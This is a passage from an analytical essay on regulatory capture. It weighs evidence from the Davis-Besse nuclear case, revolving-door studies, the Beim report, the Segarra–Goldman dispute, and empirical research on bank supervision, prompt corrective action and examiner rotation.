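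### FirstEnergy's incomplete statements

The NRC requires operators to give it complete and accurate information, and it told GAO that it has to rely heavily on them. In Ideastream's *davis besse documentary* (2002), David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had long criticised the NRC, said FirstEnergy had failed to report earlier signs of corrosion, including acid crystals in 1998 so thick that workers could not see the metal. Federal authorities later penalised FirstEnergy for incomplete statements.

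Those omissions reduce the NRC's share of the blame for missing the cavity. A resident inspector who reads that workers have cleaned the head has some reason to believe it, and accurate reports might have led a specialist to ask what was under the acid. The omissions do much less to excuse the November decision. By then the NRC had rejected FirstEnergy's photographs and concluded that the plant was probably leaking, so the staff were no longer relying on the company's assurances about the nozzles. But they did rely on its figure for the chance of core damage and on its description of the extra safety measures.

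A regulator that depends on operators' reports also has to make false ones expensive. In 2003 the NRC could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day, while replacement power during an ordinary refuelling cost FirstEnergy about $550,000 a day. But the long shutdown after the cavity was found cost the company about $640 million. Unlike the owners of an insolvent thrift, FirstEnergy's shareholders had a great deal to lose, which suggests that its managers underestimated the danger more than they knowingly gambled on it.

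### What the NRC changed

The NRC appointed a task force, and by March 2004 the agency had carried out 21 of the 51 resulting recommendations that GAO was tracking. From February 2003 it required operators to examine vessel heads more thoroughly. It trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and told them to review five years of plant records for recurring faults. It also tightened its rules on documenting decisions like the one in November 2001, and planned stronger guidance on checking what operators reported. GAO expected the extra work on vessel heads and operators' repair programmes to add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year, whereas the NRC's cuts in 2026 went in the opposite direction. In January 2004 Collins, by then a deputy executive director, agreed in his *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (2004) that the NRC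 needed to improve at identifying such problems.

These changes dealt mainly with corrosion and the handling of information. The NRC rejected a task force recommendation to study how operators weigh cost when they plan inspections and repairs. It also refused GAO's request to directly assess each operator's commitment to safety, saying this would be subjective and would involve the agency in running the plants.

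GAO wanted written guidance on when to shut a plant down, including what standard of evidence to apply. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of cases. It said its most senior managers would consult the experts and decide in the rare cases that were unclear.

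## Careers, pay and shared outlook

When a regulator leaves hard cases to its officials' judgement, as the NRC does, critics suspect that the officials will come to favour the firm, either because they hope to work there one day or because they have spent so long with its managers that they see problems the same way. Researchers can sometimes find evidence of the hope for a job in career records and salaries. A shared outlook is much harder to detect, because an official who has one may sincerely believe that he is serving the public.

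### Two predictions about the revolving door

Critics use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between a supervisor and the firms it supervises. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* describes the usual worry that officials who want an industry job will signal their interest by being lenient. Sheila Bair, who headed the FDIC during the 2008 financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

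A rival theory, which Zheng calls the human-capital theory in *The revolving door*, predicts that ambition makes officials stricter. A bank that faces tough examinations wants employees who know the rules and how examiners think, and an examiner can show that she knows both by finding real faults. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) describes a related benign view, that the movement of staff helps agencies attract more capable people.

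Both motives could affect the same examiner. If she shows that a bank's model understates its losses, the bank's head of risk learns that she is good at her job and also that her findings can cost the bank money. Bank supervision is confidential, so rival banks never see her finding, and the employer best placed to judge her skill is the one she has annoyed. Strictness therefore seems to help the job prospects of an examiner who works on one bank less than those of a prosecutor whose cases make the news.

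### What career records show

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested the two predictions with career histories from CVs that more than 35,000 current and former federal and state bank regulators had posted on a professional networking website. In a blog post on the paper, the economist John Cochrane (2014) read one of its charts as showing that about 10 percent of these people moved between regulation and industry each year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

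Agencies were also losing recruits faster. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best-educated staff tended to leave soonest.

Lucca and colleagues compared states and found that more people left regulation when enforcement was intense. More people also joined it, and the flow in was much larger than the flow out. If examiners traded leniency for jobs, banks should have hired more of them where and when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues therefore concluded that the pattern did not fit a "quid-pro-quo" but did fit what they call "regulatory schooling", in which people work in regulation partly to acquire skills that banks will pay for.

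This is reasonable evidence against a general trade in favours, but it compares states and periods, not individual examiners. Intense enforcement makes banks short of compliance staff, and they may then hire lenient examiners as readily as strict ones. A finding that an examiner quietly dropped would also not appear in her state's count of enforcement actions. A better test would compare how an examiner treated the bank that later hired her with how she treated the other banks she examined.

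In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) followed executives and directors of American financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and identified those who had worked for the main federal financial regulators or for FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Of 994 listed firms, 31 percent had at least one such person. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 percent over the period, and firms paid these executives a salary premium.

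Investors evidently valued these hires. On the day a firm announced one, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry, or 0.8 percent if the recruit was joining as a director or one of the top three executives. For a firm worth $10 billion, 0.6 percent is $60 million, far more than a salary. Investors might have been paying for connections at the agency or for better management. But in the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management activity increased, especially if the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors financial firms' risk. Shive and Forster did not find this effect at unregulated firms.

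These results suggest that firms hire former regulators at least partly for their skills. But a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former examiner to help, so the hire may not have caused the change. The results also cover only what people did after they changed jobs, so they don't show whether those people had been lenient as regulators. An examiner could go easy on a bank for years and still manage its risks well after joining it.

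More recent work by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang does examine conduct in office, by tracing the careers of senior federal regulators. Those who moved between government and industry issued more enforcement actions than those who did not, and oversaw more rules and more complex ones. The researchers regard this as evidence against capture. The enforcement actions support that view, but the complexity of the rules is more ambiguous evidence, because an official who plans to sell her knowledge of the rules benefits if others find them hard to understand. Senior officials, unlike examiners, also make many of their decisions in public, where future employers can see them.

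The revolving door can do harm even if it doesn't make regulators lenient. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified American banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", which is roughly how much a person's time in government is worth to an employer. They argue that this gives the largest banks more influence than their competitors.

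Zheng sums up the empirical literature as finding either no conclusive evidence of capture or evidence of more aggressive regulation. This is a good reason to doubt that job-seeking generally makes regulators lenient, but a weaker reason to trust a particular examiner who has spent four years at one bank and would like a job in the same city at three times the salary. Restrictions such as cooling-off periods also have a drawback, since Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on movement may make it harder for agencies to recruit and keep able staff.

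### Three ways of coming round to a firm's view

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators can favour an industry even when they want nothing from it. They are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social network. Kwak wrote mainly about policy made in Washington, but all three influences could also affect an examiner who meets the same bank treasurer every week for three years.

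An examiner and a treasurer may have similar degrees, use the same jargon and share an impatience with head office. Kwak cites experiments in which people gave more money to members of their own group even though the groups were arbitrary. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

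The treasurer also earns several times as much as the examiner and has a team of mathematicians. In one experiment, the organisers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and those people received better offers in a bargaining game. An examiner who cannot follow the bank's risk model may doubt herself before she doubts the model. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but the treasurer's salary is no evidence of whether his model works. Kwak thinks regulators before 2008 faced this problem on a large scale, because they had to choose between crude capital rules and statistical models that famous economists supported.

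An embedded examiner sees the bank's managers constantly, whatever she writes about the bank. Kwak describes a study of supermarket cashiers whose productivity depended on that of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work. The effect disappeared if their shifts seldom overlapped. The examiner also works in view of people she sees often, the bank's managers, while the depositors she protects will never know who she is.

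The career and cultural motives can reinforce each other. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so even an official with no plans to leave could find former colleagues lobbying her. An official who hopes to leave has a reason to believe that banks need little supervision, because that belief lets her help her career without feeling that she has betrayed her principles.

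The strength of these influences in practice is uncertain. People in most of the experiments played for small sums and had no professional duty to be impartial. Kwak also accepts that such influences are a permanent part of human life, so they cannot by themselves explain why regulators became more lenient in particular decades. They can also work against the firm, since staff at an environmental agency often identify with its cause and some bank examiners presumably resent rich treasurers. Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where officials and managers are alike, the industry has high status and the questions are technical. All three conditions apply to the largest banks. The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed’s regulatory dog* argues that the close relationship needed for continuous supervision makes some cultural capture unavoidable.

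### The Beim report

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. The news organisation ProPublica described the inquiry in 2014. Beim could question anyone, had eight senior staff to help him, and interviewed dozens of employees. The New York Fed intended to keep his 27-page report secret, which probably made the employees more candid.

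Many of the people Beim interviewed said that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Risk specialists complained that the "relationship managers" stationed at each bank acted as gatekeepers and protected the bank. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, but he refused.

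Beim also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers made decisions by consensus, and findings went through layers of review that weakened them. These problems are distinct from deference to banks, but they make that deference more damaging. Suppose five people must agree to a finding, and each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to soften it for the bank's sake. If they act independently, at least one will want to soften about 41 percent of findings.

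Beim reported what employees believed and did not measure how banks fared under more and less deferential supervisors. Interviews after a disaster also tend to produce complaints about management. Still, the employees' accounts went against the interest of the New York Fed, which had commissioned the report. Beim advised it to hire people who would speak up, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". Dudley thanked him, but Beim says he never heard from Dudley about it again. The commission investigating the financial crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

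### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

On 31 October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her in its team at Goldman Sachs. It fired her on 23 May 2012. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

Segarra had to assess how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, using a Federal Reserve guidance letter on compliance at large banks. She concluded that the bank had no firm-wide policy that met the guidance. According to minutes of a December 2011 meeting, a Goldman executive said that "there is no one policy per se". The following April, Segarra asked the executive responsible for conflicts whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest, and the executive said no.

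Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, disagreed with Segarra's conclusion after a colleague found a section on conflicts in the bank's published code of conduct. At a tense meeting in May that Segarra recorded, Silva and his deputy pressed her to drop it. Silva suggested saying that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" that it had to "dramatically improve". She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Silva dismissed her eight days later.

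Silva's wording might have been the fairer description, and it would still have called for large changes at Goldman. He wanted her to change the finding herself, which is more troubling. If he had overruled her in writing, later reviewers could have read both opinions and his reasons.

The New York Fed told ProPublica that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and that staff had several ways to raise concerns. Her supervisor had warned her that colleagues thought she had sharp elbows, and on the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, but one former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". Goldman said that its approach to conflicts had long been comprehensive, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there three times. If she did, her case does not fit the idea that job-seekers go easy on future employers, because she produced a finding that her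 more lenient colleagues tried to soften.

The recordings also cover Goldman's January 2012 deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. The deal helped Santander meet a capital requirement. Silva called it "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have. After a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that hard questions would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything.

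The examiner had a point, because Goldman had volunteered the information, and Ayres and Braithwaite would also want to reward candour. But the team does not seem to have decided what to do if Goldman ignored the letter. Segarra suggested checking whether Goldman had followed anti-money-laundering guidance, which might have given the team firmer grounds to act, but according to ProPublica the others ignored her.

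Fear of another financial panic could explain Silva's caution as well as a shared outlook could. He said that he had vomited from fear during the 2008 panic and that the experience still influenced him. Segarra alleged that Silva worried Goldman could "explode" if its customers learned about its conflicts policy. He does not seem to have come to admire Goldman. He told his team he had found it "extraordinarily disappointing" when its executives at first balked at helping to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008.

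Segarra sued under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), Judge Abrams dismissed the case before trial. She held that the law protects people who report possible violations of a "law or regulation", which does not include advisory guidance, and that refusing to change a finding does not count as providing information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims against Silva and two colleagues in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) and rejected the claim against the New York Fed in a separate order. Neither court decided why the New York Fed had fired her. Examiners often argue about guidance and good practice, so on Abrams's reading the law does not protect them in many of the disputes where they are most likely to need it.

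### Telling capture from persuasion

Silva may simply have found Goldman's code of conduct convincing. Good arguments and cultural capture can lead an official to the same decision, and he may be unable to tell which influenced him. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

An agency could separate the effect of good arguments from that of personal ties by giving the same file to a second examiner, with the same training and standards, who has never met the bank's managers. If good arguments persuaded the first examiner, the second should usually agree. If the second is regularly harsher, either the ties matter or the first examiner knows something that is not in the file. Later results would help to decide between those explanations. If the first examiner is lenient because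 she knows more, the banks she passes should get into trouble no more often than those the second examiner would pass. An agency could also test the effect of status by showing examiners identical arguments, attributed to a famous bank in some files and an obscure one in others.

Kwak's evidence comes mostly from experiments on people who were not regulators, and he doubts that similar experiments would be practical for regulatory policy. His doubt seems too pessimistic for supervision, where agencies keep detailed files, employ many examiners and eventually learn which firms failed. In 2021, a new supervisory team did something like a second review of Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity and reached a harsher view. But the team was also larger and applied stricter standards, so the change of examiners may not explain the difference.

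The Goldman dispute included a crude version of the same test. Segarra and another examiner say that compliance specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her about Goldman's policies. ProPublica showed the code of conduct to two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners, and both said it fell short of the guidance. The opposition came from people who worked on Goldman every day, as Kwak's theory would predict. But the specialists also knew more about compliance than Silva's generalists did, and those at other banks had heard the case from Segarra. Ruling out expertise as the explanation would have required asking compliance specialists who had been stationed at Goldman for years.

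## Measured effects of closeness on strictness

Investigators studied Silicon Valley Bank, the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse because something had gone badly wrong, so these cases are a biased sample. Suppose supervisors hesitate at 80 of every 100 troubled banks, 10 of the 100 fail, and hesitation has no effect on which ones fail. Inquiries into the 10 failures would still find slow escalation in about 8 of them. They would miss that supervisors had also hesitated at about 72 of the 90 survivors, the same proportion. Inquiries also leave out cases where an examiner got on well with a bank's treasurer for years and caught a problem early.

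Supervisors spend most of their time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison across banks would show that the closely supervised ones have more problems. The useful studies therefore use cases in which something unrelated to a bank's condition determined who supervised it or how closely.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

State examiners take turns with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC in examining most American banks with state charters. A 1994 law led the federal agencies to accept state examinations in place of their own, so the examiners alternate every year, or every 18 months at smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, neither group should have systematically examined the banks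 in worse years.

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. The gap at any single examination was modest. After a bank's first federal examination in the data, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and at the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100.

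The banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when it was federal examiners' turn to supervise them, although their lending grew just as fast. Some evidence suggested that they began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

The state examiners may have been right and the federal ones too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with a wider gap had more bank failures. Among individual banks, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank". This second result is partly circular, because problem banks are those that examiners rate 4 or 5, and harsh examiners give more of those ratings. The link with failures avoids this flaw, but states with lenient examiners may differ in other ways, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they need further assumptions to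 treat these patterns as causal.

The gap between state and federal examiners widened when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate made its examiners about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones, the largest effect among the explanations Agarwal and colleagues tested. They infer that state examiners care more about local jobs and lending. Skill also mattered. States that spent more on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were stricter. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

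Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found no support for corruption or the revolving door as explanations for the differences between states, although they had written in an earlier draft (2012) that industry capture could explain some of them. The later tests do not rule out every form of capture. They measure corruption by indicators such as convictions of public officials and rankings of state ethics laws, which would not detect an examiner who had come to see things as bankers do. State examiners were also softer on larger banks, which employ more people, pay higher fees and are harder to understand, so this result fits several explanations.

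The study's main weakness is that state and federal examiners differ in many ways besides their attachment to the state, including their training and their agencies' funding. The rotation also covered only banks rated 1 or 2, most of them small. The study therefore provides much less evidence about how examiners treat banks that are plainly in trouble than about how they treat banks that seem healthy.

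### Auditors who return to the same factory

Agarwal and colleagues compared agencies, so their results cannot show what happens when the same person returns repeatedly to the same firm. The best evidence comes from outside government. Companies that buy from distant factories often rely on private auditors to check working conditions against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what influences these auditors' findings.

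Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that audit teams reported fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. In an earlier summary, Toffel (2015) attributed this to individual auditors who had audited the factory before, which suggests that the effect depends on the auditor's past visits rather than the auditing firm's.

Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations. Similarly, states with more experienced bank examiners were stricter. People often confuse this general experience with familiarity with one firm, but auditors who have inspected many factories seem to notice more, and they report less at a factory they have already inspected.

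However, the number of reported violations is an imperfect measure of strictness. A factory may have fixed what the auditor found last time, so an equally strict auditor would find less on the second visit. The fairest comparison is between returning and new auditors at factories that have had the same number of audits. Even that comparison could be biased if auditing firms send auditors back to factories where visits go smoothly. Factory auditors also lack a bank examiner's legal powers, and some are paid by the supplier, an arrangement that was itself associated with fewer reported violations.

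### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Removing supervisors who know the firms they oversee can do harm, even if familiarity makes them softer. In September 1983 the Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, but Arkansas's delegation in Congress blocked it until the delegation lost influence. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise between them.

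Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment because the reasons for it were unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Examinations in the district fell by 28 percent, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days. Supervision took about two years to return to normal. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with thrifts elsewhere that had to follow the same federal rules.

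The thrifts with little supervision shifted into commercial property, land development and construction. On average over the period after the move, the share of their assets in these riskier investments rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at other thrifts, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts at the time had net worth of only about 3.5 percent of assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could have made many of them insolvent. The thrifts with little supervision also grew 15 to 21 percent more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used more goodwill and similar accounting devices. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other thrifts.

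Early in 1986 the other eleven Home Loan Banks agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign in the district. The extra risk taking stopped increasing when they arrived, although they had no local knowledge of the thrifts. This suggests that supervisors can restrain firms without first building a relationship with them. Their task was easier than usual, though, because many of the thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination, so even outsiders had plenty to find.

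Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurer $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they inferred the number of failures from the usual link between risky assets and failure at thrifts elsewhere, then multiplied it by the district's average cost per failure. In the published version, they attribute part of the higher cost of failures in the district to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021).

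Two comparisons count against the obvious alternative explanation, which is that oil dominated parts of the district's economy. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, still took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks of similar size in the same areas, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. These checks are good, but the experiment depends on one district, so anything else that affected thrifts but not banks in those five states after late 1983 would look the same in the data.

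Moving the office to Dallas brought it closer to Texas thrifts and took it farther from those in Arkansas, yet Texas thrifts increased their risky lending about as much as the rest of the district. With so few supervisors left, the office's location apparently mattered little. The supervisors who resigned had worked for an institution that the thrifts owned, which may have affected their judgement, but the thrifts still behaved worse without them.

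### More hours from the Federal Reserve

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) examines a less extreme case than the loss of nearly all supervision. It compares banks that all had supervisors but received different amounts of attention. The Federal Reserve supervises through twelve regional districts, and each district gives extra time to its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth in one district may be the same size as a bank that ranks ninth in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, the five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50 percent more hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

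Hirtle and colleagues matched banks that ranked high in their districts, and so received more supervisory attention, with similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the closely watched banks, and their earnings and stock returns were less volatile. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 percent lower earnings volatility. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

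A low figure for bad loans could reflect either careful lending or lax accounting. In the study of state and federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans under the stricter examiners, presumably because the examiners made them admit to loans that had already gone wrong. A supervisor who was too friendly might let a bank report fewer. The less volatile share returns are better evidence, since a bank cannot produce them just by relabelling its loans. The closely watched banks also seemed to set aside money for losses more conservatively.

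Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that a bank might gain influence over supervisors who spend more time on it, and so become riskier. Their results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the extra attention. But the largest banks in a district may have been safer for other reasons, such as a stronger local position they did not want to risk. The banks with permanent teams are also the hardest to match, because few banks of their size rank low in any district.

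The researchers had ties to supervision. All three worked at the New York Fed, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board. An employer that supervises banks has an interest in findings that supervision works, but it is also the only source of records such as supervisors' hours.

### Closed field offices and share prices

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) comes closest to measuring the effect of physical nearness. It follows banks after an American regulator closed the field offices that had supervised them. These banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, all of which raised their risk of failure.

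If the local supervisors had been thoroughly captured, closing their offices should have made little difference, or even made the banks more careful. In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest. They identify nearness as one channel, but its effect is hard to isolate because closing an office can also give a bank new examiners who visit less often and know less about it. A regulator may also close offices where it expects the least trouble, although comparing banks in the same area reduces that problem.

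Shareholders seem to have valued supervision too. Bisetti (2023) studied a policy change that reduced Federal Reserve supervision of some banks, and found that the ratio of their equity's market value to its book value fell by 7 percent compared with other banks. One explanation is that supervisors monitor managers in ways that also help shareholders. However, share prices cannot show whether the supervisors were strict, since investors might value a friendly supervisor for other reasons.

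### Attention, nearness, tenure and local loyalty

The studies seem to disagree about whether closeness is good or bad, partly because the word can mean several things. Supervisors can spend a lot of time on a firm, work near it, supervise it for many years, or care about the place where it does business. The table shows which of these differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Attention | Nearness | Time with the same firm | Local loyalty |
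|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal examiners (Agarwal and colleagues) | Similar schedule | May differ | Not measured | Main explanation offered |
| Returning factory auditors (Short and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Main difference | Not measured |
| Move to Dallas (Kandrac and Schlusche) | Fell sharply | Rose for some, fell for others | Ended for most | Not measured |
| Largest banks in a district (Hirtle and colleagues) | Main difference | Not measured | Not measured | May differ |
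| Closed field offices (Gopalan and colleagues) | May have fallen | Fell | May have ended | May have fallen |

The evidence on attention is the strongest. Two studies with quite different designs found that firms took less risk when supervisors spent more time on them. There is also good evidence that state examiners are more lenient when the local economy is weak. Local loyalty is a plausible reason, but another possibility is that less skilled examiners struggle most in a downturn. Nearness probably helps, but no study here separates it cleanly from the extra visits and local knowledge that usually come with it.

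Time with the same firm matters most for the design of resident supervision, but it has the least evidence. The factory audits suggest that familiarity makes people more lenient, but they don't show whether a bank examiner becomes noticeably more lenient after three years or after ten. The NRC has lengthened the time a resident inspector may stay at one plant, and neither the bank studies nor the factory audits show whether the new limit is too long. A supervisory agency that replaced examiners on fixed dates could study the effect in its own files by comparing each departing examiner's last rating with the successor's first. Because the dates would be set in advance, as they were for the state and federal examiners, a pattern of harsher first ratings would be hard to attribute to changes at the banks.

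A resident examiner whose judgement has softened may still be better than a visiting one. Suppose a bank has 100 serious faults. A visiting examiner finds 40 and acts on 90 percent of them, so the bank has to fix 36. A resident examiner finds 70 and acts on only 60 percent, so the bank has to fix 42. The resident is more lenient about each fault but gets more of them fixed, and remains the better choice until the share acted on falls to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Hirtle and colleagues could find that attention makes banks safer while Short and colleagues found that familiar auditors report less.

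Extra attention reduced risk most in downturns, but state examiners were also most lenient when unemployment was high. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended a safeguard for Europe, which was then planning to share bank supervision between national authorities and a central one. They proposed fixed conditions under which the more distant central authority could step in, especially in bad times and at large banks.

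## Safeguards and their record

The fixed conditions that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for Europe are a form of mandatory trigger. Other safeguards keep the supervisor's discretion but are meant to change who exercises it, who checks it or who pays for supervision.

### Prompt corrective action

After the thrift crisis, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which requires supervisors to respond in steps as a bank's capital falls. This system, called prompt corrective action, weakens several motives for delay. A supervisor who must close a bank cannot wait in order to protect his own reputation, a legislator who intervenes for the bank can seek fewer concessions, and bankers have more reason to believe a threat that the supervisor cannot easily withdraw.

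| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 percent or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 to 5 percent | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4 percent | Must submit a plan to restore capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 percent | Supervisor must also impose measures such as a share sale, a merger or new managers |
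| Critically undercapitalised | 2 percent or less, counting only tangible equity | Closure or government control within 90 days, with exceptions |

Banks must also meet ratios that weight each asset by its risk, and the worst result determines the bank's category. The supervisor can choose another course at the 90-day deadline if the FDIC agrees that it would better protect the insurance fund, but the two agencies must reconsider every 90 days. After about nine months, a bank can stay open only if it has positive net worth, both agencies certify that it is viable, and it meets certain other conditions.

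A trigger can close a bank that would have recovered. It may also force many closures at once in a crisis, when closures do the most harm and legislators are most tempted to suspend the rule.

Prompt corrective action had its first severe test between 2008 and 2011, when more than 400 insured banks failed. According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required GAO to study how it had affected the insurance fund. GAO's 2011 study found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

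That comparison leaves out banks that raised capital to avoid the lower categories and survived, so it shows only that the triggers came too late to meet the law's main aim of closing banks before they cost the insurer much, not that they were useless. A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records its losses. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and capital of 2, but its assets would fetch only 80. If the supervisor closes it that day, as the law requires, the insurer still loses 18.

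Supervisors often know about a bank's problems early. GAO noted in 2019 that supervisors had found underlying risks at big banks before the 2007–2009 crisis but had not always acted on them. The changes GAO discussed in 2011 included higher capital thresholds and an additional trigger that did not depend on capital.

### Why the trigger missed Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until it failed. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them to maturity. A bank of SVB's size could also exclude most unrealised losses on its other bonds from its regulatory capital.

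A trigger based on market values would have worked better. SVB had about $209 billion of assets and $15.5 billion of capital, so it would have become critically undercapitalised once its unrecorded losses passed about $11 billion, which had happened by the autumn of 2022. But rising interest rates cut the value of bonds at banks across the country that year, and most of those banks survived. The trigger would also have been of little use if supervisors had taken the full 90 days to act, because the run on SVB took only two days.

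The thrift crisis is an older example of the same weakness. A trigger tied to the Bank Board's measure of capital would have missed nine in ten of the thrifts that had no tangible capital left in 1984.

A trigger therefore needs a measure that moves early and that the firm cannot manipulate. Market prices, deposit withdrawals and very fast growth are harder for a bank to manipulate than its own estimate of its loan losses. But early measures raise more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks are going to fail, and an early signal flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 114 banks, of which only 16 would fail.

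Closing all 114 would be absurd, but it might be well worth requiring each of them to raise some capital, or requiring their supervisors to explain in writing why they had not acted. The FDIC's 2023 rule similarly requires examiners to justify not escalating a serious finding. It also fills a gap GAO identified in 2019, when it found that regulators' procedures for escalating concerns were incomplete.

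### Rotation

Regulators rotate supervisors to keep them from growing too familiar with one firm. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) reports that the Federal Reserve's regional banks replace the managers of their big-bank teams every five years to give each firm a reviewer with "fresh eyes". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also moves the head of each large-bank team after five years. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) reports that leaders of the smaller groups within a team can stay for ten years.

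The OCC's limits still allow a group leader who has overseen a bank's credit risk for ten years to take over its asset management and spend another ten years at the same bank. In August 2018 the policy covered only 23.2 percent of the OCC's large-bank staff. The rest, who presumably have much of the daily contact with bankers, worked under a union agreement that did not include the policy. Yet the OCC used only two indicators of its exposure to capture, compliance with the policy and the tone of its press coverage.

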